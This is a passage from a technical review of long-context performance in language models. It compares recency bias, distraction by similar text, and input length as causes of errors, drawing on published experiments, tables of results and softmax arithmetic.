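If $m$ is 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back with 10 layers and 285 tokens back with 30. A stronger penalty moves the peak toward the question, and more layers move it toward the start.

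Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combined the mask, the residual connections and the position encoding in one model of how strongly each input token affects the output. They compared its predictions with measurements on ten trained language models, the largest with 176 billion parameters. The average error was 0.09, on a scale where 1 is the full length of the input, while a version without residual connections had an error of 0.62. Most of the inputs were only 256 tokens long. Like Chowdhury, they measured influence on the output, and they leave the link between low influence and failed retrieval to future work.

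Training data also shape the bias. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to look up a label among eight item-label pairs. When the right pair was always either first or last during training, networks with position encodings developed a U-shaped accuracy curve. When the right pair was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favored early pairs, but no U appeared. This suggests that an architectural tendency need not produce a matching pattern of errors. It does not contradict Chowdhury's finding, which concerns influence inside the network rather than accuracy.

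Even if the training data favored no position, they would contain few long distances between tokens. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, point out that in a text of $L$ tokens, a distance of $d$ occurs only $L - d$ times. A text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbors but only one pair at the maximum distance, and shorter texts do not contain that distance. When texts from SlimPajama, a public training corpus, were cut to 2,048 tokens, distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5% of the total.

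To test whether this scarcity matters, An and colleagues trained two models from scratch, one with a window of 2,000 tokens and one with 4,000. During training, they measured the longest input in which each model could find at least two of four planted numbers. The model with the larger window could handle 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the model with the smaller window needed about a trillion. But when each model became able to handle 1,280 tokens, it had trained on that distance about 100 billion times. The number of times a model had trained on a distance therefore predicted how well it could use that distance, whatever the size of its window.

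### What moving the evidence proves

If moving the evidence to the end restores performance, that shows position matters, but not that position caused the original loss. In the softmax example, ten hard distractors cut the evidence's share of attention from 97% to 21%, so they caused the loss. If being next to the question adds 2 to a passage's score, moving the evidence there raises its share to 67%. An experimenter who saw this recovery might blame recency bias, although the original position did no harm.

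This objection applies to both attention sorting and the Replay prompt in Task Haystack. It is weaker against *Lost in the Middle*, where only the passage's position changes and the content and length stay the same, so any difference in performance must be an effect of position. But that comparison cannot explain why a model does worse with the evidence in the best position than with the evidence alone.

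An and colleagues gave a stronger reply by leaving the text where it was and changing only the distances that the model computes. Their method, STRING, needs no retraining. It replaces the largest third of the distances with smaller ones that the model has had more training on, while keeping the nearest 128 tokens closest. In a window of 128,000 tokens, the model treats a passage 100,000 tokens back as if it were about 57,000 tokens back.

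On RULER, a set of 13 mostly synthetic tests, STRING raised Llama-3.1-70B's score at 128,000 tokens from 66.6 to 81.7, and Qwen2-72B's from 53.7 to 84.6. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3 points. The input text was the same, so the gains must come from the change in computed distance. STRING brings early distractors closer as well as early evidence, so the gains are unlikely to come only from favoring evidence over distractors.

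This is good evidence that distance caused part of the original loss in those models. But an effect of distance can be recency bias or a pure length effect, and STRING would help in both cases.

### Position bias in the models of 2026

Large models now show little position bias on short English inputs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test with 500 questions per language, placing the answer document at five different positions. They turned off the models' extended reasoning and measured the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions.

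| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

A gap of 2.1 points is about 10 questions out of 500. The best and worst of five scores will nearly always differ by chance, so the smallest gaps may not reflect any bias. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune to such bias. However, 20 documents take up little of a modern context window, so these results don't cover the nearly full windows in which Veseli and colleagues found the strongest preference for the end.

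Smaller models still favor late evidence in longer inputs. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters made the best use of evidence in the last tenth of a 32,000-token input. Evidence in early and middle positions gave them little of the benefit it gave when presented without the other text.

Recency bias does not depend on attention. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compared a transformer with two state-space models, which read the input in order and keep a running summary instead of attending to earlier tokens. All three were small, older models trained on the same corpus. The answer document was placed at different positions among nine fixed distractors. Moving it from the middle to the end raised accuracy by 7.5 points in the transformer and by 7.7 and 10.5 points in the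 state-space models. Moving it from the middle to the start helped only the transformer, by 5.2 points. This fits the view that causal attention favors the start, while the preference for the end has a broader cause, such as the training text.

Prompt layout also affects the size of these biases. When Behera and colleagues put the question before the documents instead of after them, a state-space model's advantage for information at the end fell from 7 points to 1. A model that already has the question can keep the relevant details as it processes the documents, so some apparent recency bias may come from putting the question last. In another test, a different prompt template cut the transformer's advantage for information at the start from 7 points to 0.5.

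In some tasks, models favor earlier text instead. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that when pieces of evidence conflicted, the earlier ones contributed more in all seven models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet. A model that finds a single fact most easily near the end of its input may therefore give more weight to the first of two conflicting statements.

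## The case for distraction

Distraction can explain why a model does worse with the evidence in the best position of a long input than with the evidence alone, which recency bias cannot explain. A 200-page contract has more clauses that resemble the relevant one than a two-page contract does, and on this explanation those similar clauses cause the errors, rather than the length itself. If so, one competing sentence should cause errors even in a 50-word problem, where neither distance nor length can matter much.

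### One irrelevant sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested for distraction with grade-school math problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years, and the model must work out Jessica's age. The altered version adds a sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer, 24.

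The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of math word problems, and used templates to write 58,052 altered versions, each with one added sentence. The added sentences differed in whether they were on the problem's topic, whether they mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem, and whether their number was similar in size to the problem's own numbers. They tested a random sample of 4,000 versions, mostly on code-davinci-002, a long-outdated OpenAI model. The table gives that model's results in percent.

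| Prompting method | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | Problems solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example with reasoning steps | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| One example that splits the problem into parts | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| One example solved by a Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
| No example, only an instruction to think step by step | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |

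The last column is a severe test, because each problem had about 40 versions in the sample and a single mistake counted as failure.

The model often used the wrong number. In one problem, the task was to calculate a year's spending on soap when an $8 bar lasts two months, and the added sentence was about a neighbor who buys shampoo every 10 months. When given the prompt to split problems into parts, the model wrote that the soap was bought every 10 months and arrived at $960 instead of $48.

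Added sentences lowered accuracy the most when they were on the problem's topic. With the worked-example prompt, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Mentioning someone connected to the problem lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 68.3%, and using a number of similar size lowered it from 74.6% to 70.2%. The on-topic and off-topic versions both add one short sentence in the same place, so length and position can hardly account for the 17.6-point difference between them.

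The overall drop is less certain, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. This inflates the scores on the original problems, since some of those successes were probably lucky and any change of wording might have undone them. The selection doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of sentence.

The model could usually still reach the right answer. When it produced 20 solutions per problem, at least one was correct for 99.7% of problems, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. Telling it to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%.

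### Short problems and newer models

Mirzadeh and colleagues found a larger effect in a later test of the same kind. One irrelevant clause could cut accuracy on such problems by up to 65%, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). But when *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added increasing amounts of distracting text to the 100 problems on which that test was based, only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed.

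Distraction may still affect stronger models on problems harder than grade-school ones. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a relevant-looking but unnecessary passage. The problems had a median length of 226 words, and the passage added a median of 37. It lowered average accuracy from 58.7% to 46.4%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The study had no control passage of neutral text, but the added length alone is unlikely to explain the drop because the passages were so short.

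Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, but the results leave room for some. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.1% for the 17 models that reason by default, and from 44.3% to 30.4% for the five with no reasoning mode. The difference between those losses in percentage points was not statistically significant. Relative to their starting accuracy, the reasoning models lost 17% and the others 31%.

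Even large amounts of irrelevant text do not always reduce accuracy. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic problems that needed a four-step deduction. Most models' accuracy was stable with 32 extra rules, and several models still scored 100% with 128, but a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64.

Distractors that resemble the target seem to reduce accuracy mainly when the question leaves some doubt about which item to use. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the number of distractors fixed and made them more similar to the target. Accuracy fell on math problems and fell most on analogies, where a similar distractor suggested a competing rule. It did not fall on questions about chains of facts, because the names in the question identified the right chain.

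### Reasoning models with noisy inputs

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, all since superseded, on 11 benchmarks covering question answering from documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They gave each model 2,766 problems in four settings: with no added text, after random documents, after unrelated chat histories, and after hard distractors. For document questions, the hard distractors were misleading passages that came with the benchmarks. For the other tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote texts that looked useful but did not help, and the researchers discarded any that revealed or changed the answer.

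The next table gives each model's plain average over the 11 benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores.

| Model | No added text | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
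| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

Lee and colleagues report a drop of up to 80%, but the typical drop is smaller. The 80% figure is for the weakest model in the table and comes from a harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down almost to zero. With hard distractors, this model scored 0.8 on one of the tool-use tests. The models' plain average scores fell by 21% to 45% with hard distractors and by 8% to 25% with random documents.

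Most of the added texts were longer than 12,000 tokens, so length could explain the losses from random documents. But it cannot explain why hard distractors did the most harm to all seven models, since the chat histories were longer than the hard distractors. The gap was small for gpt-oss-120b and large for most of the others. Lee and colleagues also mixed two or three kinds of added text, shortening each to keep the total length the same. The mixtures lowered accuracy more than any single kind. Content therefore mattered at a fixed length, although length may also have a separate effect.

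More reasoning did not help. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, the longer answers were more accurate on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. With hard distractors, they were less accurate on every benchmark tested. The models also wrote more as the added text became more similar to the question, but not as it became longer. This would be expected if they were working through misleading material. But a model that is already confused may also write more, so these correlations do not show that extra reasoning caused the errors.

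Training results offer some further support for the distraction explanation. Rewarding models for picking out the useful information as well as for answering correctly raised their average scores more than rewarding correct answers alone, with every kind of added text. This suggests that some of their errors had come from failing to select the right evidence. But the training also raised scores on inputs without added text, so some of the gain may not come from resisting distraction.

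### How five tokens can outweigh 30,000

The softmax function explains how a little competing text could do more harm than a great deal of neutral text. Dividing the formula for the evidence's attention weight by the evidence's own term gives

$$a^{*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-(s^{*} - s_j)}}$$

Each of the other tokens adds an amount to the sum that depends only on how far its score falls below the evidence's score. A token 12 points below adds about 0.000006, while a token half a point below adds 0.61.

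| Other text in the input | Sum | Attention on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tokens, each 12 below the evidence | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 5 tokens, each 0.5 below the evidence | 3.03 | 0.25 |
| Both of the above | 3.22 | 0.24 |
| 300,000 tokens, each 12 below the evidence | 1.84 | 0.35 |

One close competitor adds as much to the sum as about 99,000 weak tokens. Once five competitors are present, the 30,000 weak tokens make almost no difference. The first few competitors also take the largest share, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that much of the loss comes with the first 10% of hard distractors.

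But the last row shows that the same formula allows a length effect. With ten times as much neutral text, the evidence keeps only about a third of the attention, even though no other token scores close to it. The result also depends heavily on the assumed gap. If neutral tokens scored 10 below the evidence instead of 12, 30,000 of them would reduce its share to 0.42. At 14 below, its share would be 0.98. The distraction explanation therefore requires, in addition to the softmax formula, that trained models give neutral text scores so low that even a very long input adds little to the sum.

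### Why the best distractor gets stronger

Longer inputs may also contain stronger distractors, not just more of them. The highest of 1,000 random scores will usually exceed the highest of ten. A model that can separate the evidence from an average distractor may still fail when one distractor is an unusually good match.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* turns this idea into an upper bound on accuracy. The bound rests on these assumptions:

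- The input contains one decisive piece of evidence, whose score is never higher than $\gamma$.
- There are $N$ distractors, and their scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- The softmax divides every score by a fixed temperature $\tau$.
- When the evidence receives less than a share $\rho$ of the attention, the model answers correctly with probability at most $a_0$, its rate without using the evidence.

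Under these assumptions, a single distractor pushes the evidence below the share $\rho$ by itself whenever it scores above the threshold

$$b = \gamma + \tau \log\left(\tfrac{1}{\rho} - 1\right)$$

The chance that a given distractor stays below this threshold is $p = \Phi(b/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. All $N$ distractors stay below it with probability $p^N$, so the limit on accuracy is

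$$A_N \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\,p^N$$

Suppose that the model must give the evidence half of its attention, so that $\rho = 1/2$ and the logarithm vanishes, and that it never guesses correctly without the evidence. If the evidence scores three standard deviations above the average distractor, each distractor has a 0.135% chance of outscoring it. Accuracy can then be at most 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000. Keeping the limit at 87% would require a margin of about 3.6 standard deviations with 1,000 distractors and 4.2 with 10,000. The required margin grows slowly, roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, but a model with a fixed margin must eventually fail.

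Here $N$ counts only "effective" distractors, the tokens whose scores have a real chance of coming close to the evidence's score. The theorem does not specify how many tokens in an actual document qualify. If ordinary neutral text qualified, $N$ would rise with every added page and the theorem would predict a length effect.

The paper also tested the assumptions by measuring how much attention two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, gave to each filler sentence. The scores had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and with 100 sentences they were not independent. In Llama, the average highest score was still 93% to 97% of the predicted value. In Gemma, it was close to the prediction with 20 and 100 sentences but far above it with 50. Gemma still answered all 30 of the 50-sentence trials correctly, so a higher top score did not by itself cause errors.

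Gemma's accuracy also stayed at 100% with 400 generic sentences (about 5,400 tokens). One conflicting statement among 50 sentences cut accuracy to 67%, although a model can only guess between two codes that are stated in identical wording.

A fairer test kept the input fixed at 300 records and about 20,000 tokens. The model had to find one fact about a fictional character, such as the name of his castle. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the other records were unrelated, or when they described the same fictional world but gave other kinds of facts. When every record named the castle of a different character using the same sentence structure, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and more than a third of all calls to Claude had failed for technical reasons.

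Records about characters with the same surname should have been harder still, but Claude scored 100% on them and GPT-4.1 scored 98.3%. The paper suggests that the first name may still have been a clear cue. This points to a weakness in the distraction explanation, which offers no agreed way to predict which text will distract a model. If researchers identify effective distractors only by the errors they cause, no result could count against the explanation. Shi and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because they sorted their sentences by topic before testing any model.

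The same paper also tested GPT-4.1 on 100 questions that each required two paragraphs, which were placed among others. Increasing the total from about 29 paragraphs to 232 made no measurable difference to accuracy, but at about 3,700 paragraphs (512,000 tokens) it fell from 65% to 57%. This drop is far smaller than the collapse the bound would predict if every paragraph were an effective distractor and the margin were only moderate. Most of the added paragraphs were probably weak distractors, but the experiment cannot show whether the loss came from the few effective ones or from the length of the input.

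### What an unrelated sentence does inside a model

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant text interferes with an answer the model can already give. They placed short texts before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the model's raw score for "Berlin" as the next word.

| Text placed first | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
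|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

When the score for "Berlin" drops by 2.3, its odds relative to any word whose score is unchanged fall to a tenth. The longer sentence about computers did almost as much harm as a false answer, while the sentence about France helped, apparently by serving as an example of the task. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Task Haystack, where unrelated essays could do more harm than other classification tasks. Text therefore doesn't have to resemble the evidence to interfere, and resemblance can even help.

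Short unrelated sentences lowered the average score of the right answer in four of five open models without chat training and raised it in the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B. Unrelated paragraphs of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five.

Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the harm to a small number of attention heads, the attention computations that run in parallel within each layer. They looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and gave less direct support to the right answer, and called them intrusion heads. Given only the question, these heads attend mainly to the question and to the marker that opens the text. When an irrelevant sentence is added, some of that attention shifts to it.

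The information the heads then take from the sentence raises the scores of its own words, such as "Computers", and of related words, but has almost no direct effect on the score of "Berlin", the right answer. "Berlin" loses support mainly because the heads carry less information from the question, which fits the softmax account.

When Kukreja and colleagues compared the sentence with neutral filler of the same token count, instead of with the question alone, much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared. The filler apparently weakened that support too, so the loss does not show that the sentence's meaning was responsible. Some of the harm in these heads may come from adding any text, which is closer to dilution than to competition.

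To test whether the heads matter for accuracy, Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context when the model produced its next token. They left the text and its positions unchanged. On four tests with irrelevant material, blocking these heads recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy. On the math problems of Shi and colleagues, for example, irrelevant sentences cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and blocking the heads raised it to 51%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64% to 47% and recovered to 59%.

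The average is somewhat uncertain because the paper reports the recovery on one test of medical questions as 63% in its main results and 45% in an appendix. With the lower figure, the average would be about 52%. Blocking the 20 highest-ranked heads recovered only about 30%, since some of those heads also attend to useful context.

The intervention is good evidence that much of the harm comes from attention to the added text. It cannot distinguish competition from dilution, because blocking a head removes its access to both neutral and misleading text.

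Kukreja and colleagues also varied the length and position of the irrelevant text. The drop in the right answer's score stopped growing once the text reached about 50 tokens. Moving the text after the question, or into the middle of it, changed the drop very little. Both findings favor distraction over recency bias and input length, but only for short prompts. The longest text they tried was 300 tokens, while Du and colleagues used inputs of 30,000 tokens.

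## The case for input length

If length alone can cause errors, better search and ordering will not fully restore the lost accuracy, and the input has to be shorter. An experiment that supports this explanation has to rule out recency bias, distraction and failure to find the evidence. The early studies ruled out only some of these.

### The same questions with more padding

Levy and colleagues created 300 true-or-false questions that each depend on two invented facts. In one question, the model reads that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and must judge whether Samantha is younger than Julian. GPT-4 expanded each fact into a paragraph of about 125 tokens, so the shortest inputs had about 250 tokens. The researchers then padded the same questions to 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens.

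The padding consisted of copies of the two paragraphs, paragraphs from other questions of the same type, or passages from books. The two paragraphs appeared together at the start, middle or end, or separately at random positions. Averaged over five models, all long superseded, accuracy fell from 92% at 250 tokens to 68% at 3,000. Accuracy was often highest with both paragraphs at the end, but even then it fell as the input grew longer. Recency bias can explain the difference between placements, but not this decline.

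As the inputs grew, models more often replied that the text did not contain enough information. Some also answered "false" more often, although half of the correct answers were "true". Their step-by-step reasoning left out more of the necessary facts, and the odds of a wrong answer were about three times as high when facts were missing. Some of the decline may therefore come from failing to find the evidence rather than from length alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised most models' accuracy, but the benefit grew with length only for GPT-4.

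As the texts grew longer, the models' answers to the questions got worse, but their predictions of the next word in the same texts became more accurate. A developer who measures only next-word prediction would therefore miss the decline.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests much longer inputs on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model does not have to read everything. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause errors.

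In its main test, Chroma hid one sentence in a long series of essays or research papers and asked about it, for example a sentence saying that the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week. Accuracy fell as the surrounding text grew, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. Most models could answer the same questions when the input was short, so Chroma concludes that input size is the main cause of the decline. Accuracy did not vary notably across the 11 positions where the sentence was hidden, which counts against recency bias on this task.

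Distraction is harder to exclude. Chroma checked that the surrounding text did not answer the question, which rules out conflicting statements. But if the evidence matches the question only loosely, other sentences may match it about as well and distract the model, and a longer text contains more of them. Models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Shuffling changes neither the sentences nor the number of tokens, so coherent prose apparently lowers performance in a way that length cannot explain.

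Another test used 306 questions about chat histories. Models read either the whole history, which averaged 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, which averaged 300. All of them did much better with the short version. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, said the history lacked the dates needed to answer one question, although it contained them. But cutting the history also removed distractors and reduced the distance between the relevant parts and the question, so the test does not isolate the effect of length.

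The repeated-words test contained no such material. A model had to copy a text of up to 10,000 words that repeated one word, such as "apple", with a single different word, such as "apples", among them. Every model copied less accurately as the text grew. Some kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced unrelated text. Chroma scored errors relative to the length of the text, so a constant error rate would not have lowered the score as the texts got longer.

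However, the output in this test grows with the input, and the model has to count identical words, which is harder with 5,000 words than with 50. Models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the start, with few words to count before it. The decline could come from the long input, the long output or the counting.

### Four controls

Du and colleagues tried to remove the competing causes one at a time. They used four kinds of short problem: adding three of 50 listed numbers, grade-school math from GSM8K with worked steps supplied, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and programming problems from HumanEval. They split each problem into evidence and question, then added filler. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, which has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and Mistral-7B, which has one of 32,000.

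The table gives the results of the first three controls with 30,000 tokens of filler. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no filler.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler (%) | Exact recitation with essays (%) | Essays after evidence | Spaces after evidence | Spaces before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0 | 83.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 |
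| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | 89.0 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | 97.0 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 89.2 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0 | 99.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | 84.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | 68.5 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 91.0 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 |

The first control checks whether the model can find the evidence. Du and colleagues put essays between the evidence and the question and, in a separate run, asked the model to recite both word for word. Any difference from the original counted as a failure. Llama recited the same number of MMLU problems correctly with and without the essays, but solved far fewer with them. Mistral recited 99% of the number lists correctly but got only 2% of the sums right. Recitation was less reliable in other tests,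 so the "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title describes some results better than others.

Successful recitation shows that the evidence was available to the model, but not that the model used it when solving the problem. The recitation prompt included an instruction to copy and ended with the heading under which the copy should begin, while the prompt for solving the problem had no such cues. A model might copy a passage on request and still fail to look back at it when answering.

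For the second control, the researchers replaced the essays with spaces. The losses were smaller in all eight comparisons, so the content of the essays had caused part of the loss. But accuracy still fell by 7 to 48 points, even though the filler contained no words.

The evidence was still far from the question, so the third control moved the spaces in front of the evidence. Losses of 7 to 20 points remained, with the largest on the sums (20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral). Llama's loss on MMLU hardly changed, as it would if length alone were the cause. But more than half of Llama's loss on the sums disappeared, so the distance between the evidence and the question had caused much of it.

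Even spaces receive some attention, so for the fourth control Du and colleagues put filler back between the evidence and the question but masked it. The model could not attend to the filler, but it still separated the evidence from the question. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, by number of masked tokens.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler (%) | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
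|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 97.0 | −11.0 | −35.0 | −24.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86.1 | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 62.8 | −11.3 | −15.9 | −15.5 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | −5.5 | −22.0 | −16.5 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | −5.0 | −11.0 | −19.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 64.5 | −2.1 | −4.8 | −8.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 53.8 | −4.7 | −7.5 | −11.0 | −11.8 |
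| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | −7.3 | −8.5 | −10.4 | −7.9 |

Dilution cannot explain these losses, because hidden tokens add nothing to the denominator of the softmax. Llama also lost more with hidden filler than with visible spaces on all four tasks, which would be odd if dilution were the main problem. The remaining difference is the distance between the evidence and the question, although a gap of hidden tokens may be too unlike the training data to make a fair test.

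The third control tests the number of visible tokens, and the fourth tests distance. Accuracy fell in both, which suggests that each factor can hurt performance in these two models.

Du and colleagues ran every experiment only once, and the scores without filler vary between setups. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K without filler is 70.6%, 70.0%, 64.2% and 64.5% in the four sets of results. The paper also gives the drop in Llama's HumanEval score when the filler is spaces as 19.4 points in the text but 31.7 in the detailed results. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain drops of 20 points or more that recur across tasks.

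### Smaller losses in commercial models

The abstract of the published version, where Du and colleagues describe losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models, is misleading about the three commercial ones. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and 3.1 on HumanEval. Gemini 2.0 also lost nothing on the sums, lost less than 4 points on MMLU and HumanEval, and gained 6.2 points on GSM8K.

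The results for the third model, Claude, are unreliable. The model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the paper's text but Claude 3.5 in its table of results. Its scores on the sums are also identical to its HumanEval scores at every length. Both start at 90.2%, which is 148 of HumanEval's 164 problems, whereas every other score on the sums is a whole percentage. The row for the sums is therefore probably an accidental copy of the HumanEval row.

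Claude's reported loss on MMLU is 67.6 points, which would leave it with 14.6%. Even a model that had lost all access to the evidence should score about 25% by guessing among the four options. The prompt asked for only the number of the correct option, so Claude may have declined to choose or answered in a form that the scoring did not accept. Without this result, the largest loss for any commercial model at 30,000 spaces is 7.0 points.

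Du and colleagues did not test recitation on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite from long inputs. Their evidence that models fail even when they retrieve everything exactly therefore comes from two small models.

### Reciting the evidence before solving the problem

If length itself harms performance, a model should do better when it solves the same problem from a short prompt. Du and colleagues tested this with a two-step method. The model first reads the long input and copies out the relevant text. It then solves the problem from a new prompt that contains only the copied text and the question.

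The next table compares the two methods for Mistral on GSM8K problems with essay filler. It gives accuracy in percent.

| Filler tokens | Direct answer | Recite, then solve | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6 | 76.2 | 5.6 |
| 3,750 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 22.1 |
| 7,500 | 43.4 | 66.7 | 23.3 |
| 15,000 | 41.6 | 69.1 | 27.5 |
| 26,250 | 35.5 | 66.7 | 31.2 |

Recite-then-solve raised accuracy by 5.6 points even without filler, and that gain must have a cause other than input length, such as the extra step or the new prompt. But the method also made accuracy depend much less on length. At 26,250 tokens, accuracy was 35.1 points lower than with no filler under the direct method, but only 9.5 points lower under recite-then-solve.

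GPT-4o benefited less, gaining at most 4 points on two question-answering tests from RULER. That gain, from 68.4% to 72.4%, was on the harder test at 32,000 tokens. The gains on the two tests were 1.8 and 2.0 points at 4,000 tokens, and 0 and 2.2 points at 128,000. If the method worked by undoing harm from length, the gains should have been larger on longer inputs, unless GPT-4o also became worse at picking out the right documents.

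The method depends on the model copying the right text in the first step. Reducing the prompt to the relevant text also removes both the length and the content of the essays, so the gains are consistent with a length effect but could also occur if the essays had distracted the model.

### Shorter reasoning in newer models

Most newer models reason at length before answering, and a long input can shorten that reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five such models on 400 Olympiad-level math problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They posed each problem both alone and after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays. The problem always came last, so the passage did not separate any evidence from the question.

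| Model | Math alone (%) | Math after plays (%) | Change in length of math reasoning | Science alone (%) | Science after plays (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | −43% | 85.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | −32% | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | −51% | 78.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | −14% | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | −21% | 81.6 | 78.0 |

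All five models reasoned less and lost accuracy on the math problems. In the two models examined more closely, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard problems. Gemini lost the least accuracy on math and none on the science questions, where gpt-oss-120b lost 20.7 points.

The researchers then examined the reasoning of an earlier model, Qwen3-32B, on easier math problems. The plays did not seem to confuse the model, and at most its reasoning included a brief note that they were irrelevant. The model used only 12.4% less reasoning than before to reach a first answer, but the reasoning after that answer, where a model usually checks its work, was 36.1% shorter.

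To test whether the added text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost complete, deleted the last 64 tokens and let the model write them again. They changed only the amount of Shakespeare before the problem. With no added text, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 128 tokens of Shakespeare it did so in 26%, and with 16,000 tokens in 46%. With the added text, it also less often wrote "wait" and "alternatively", words that tend to introduce a second check.

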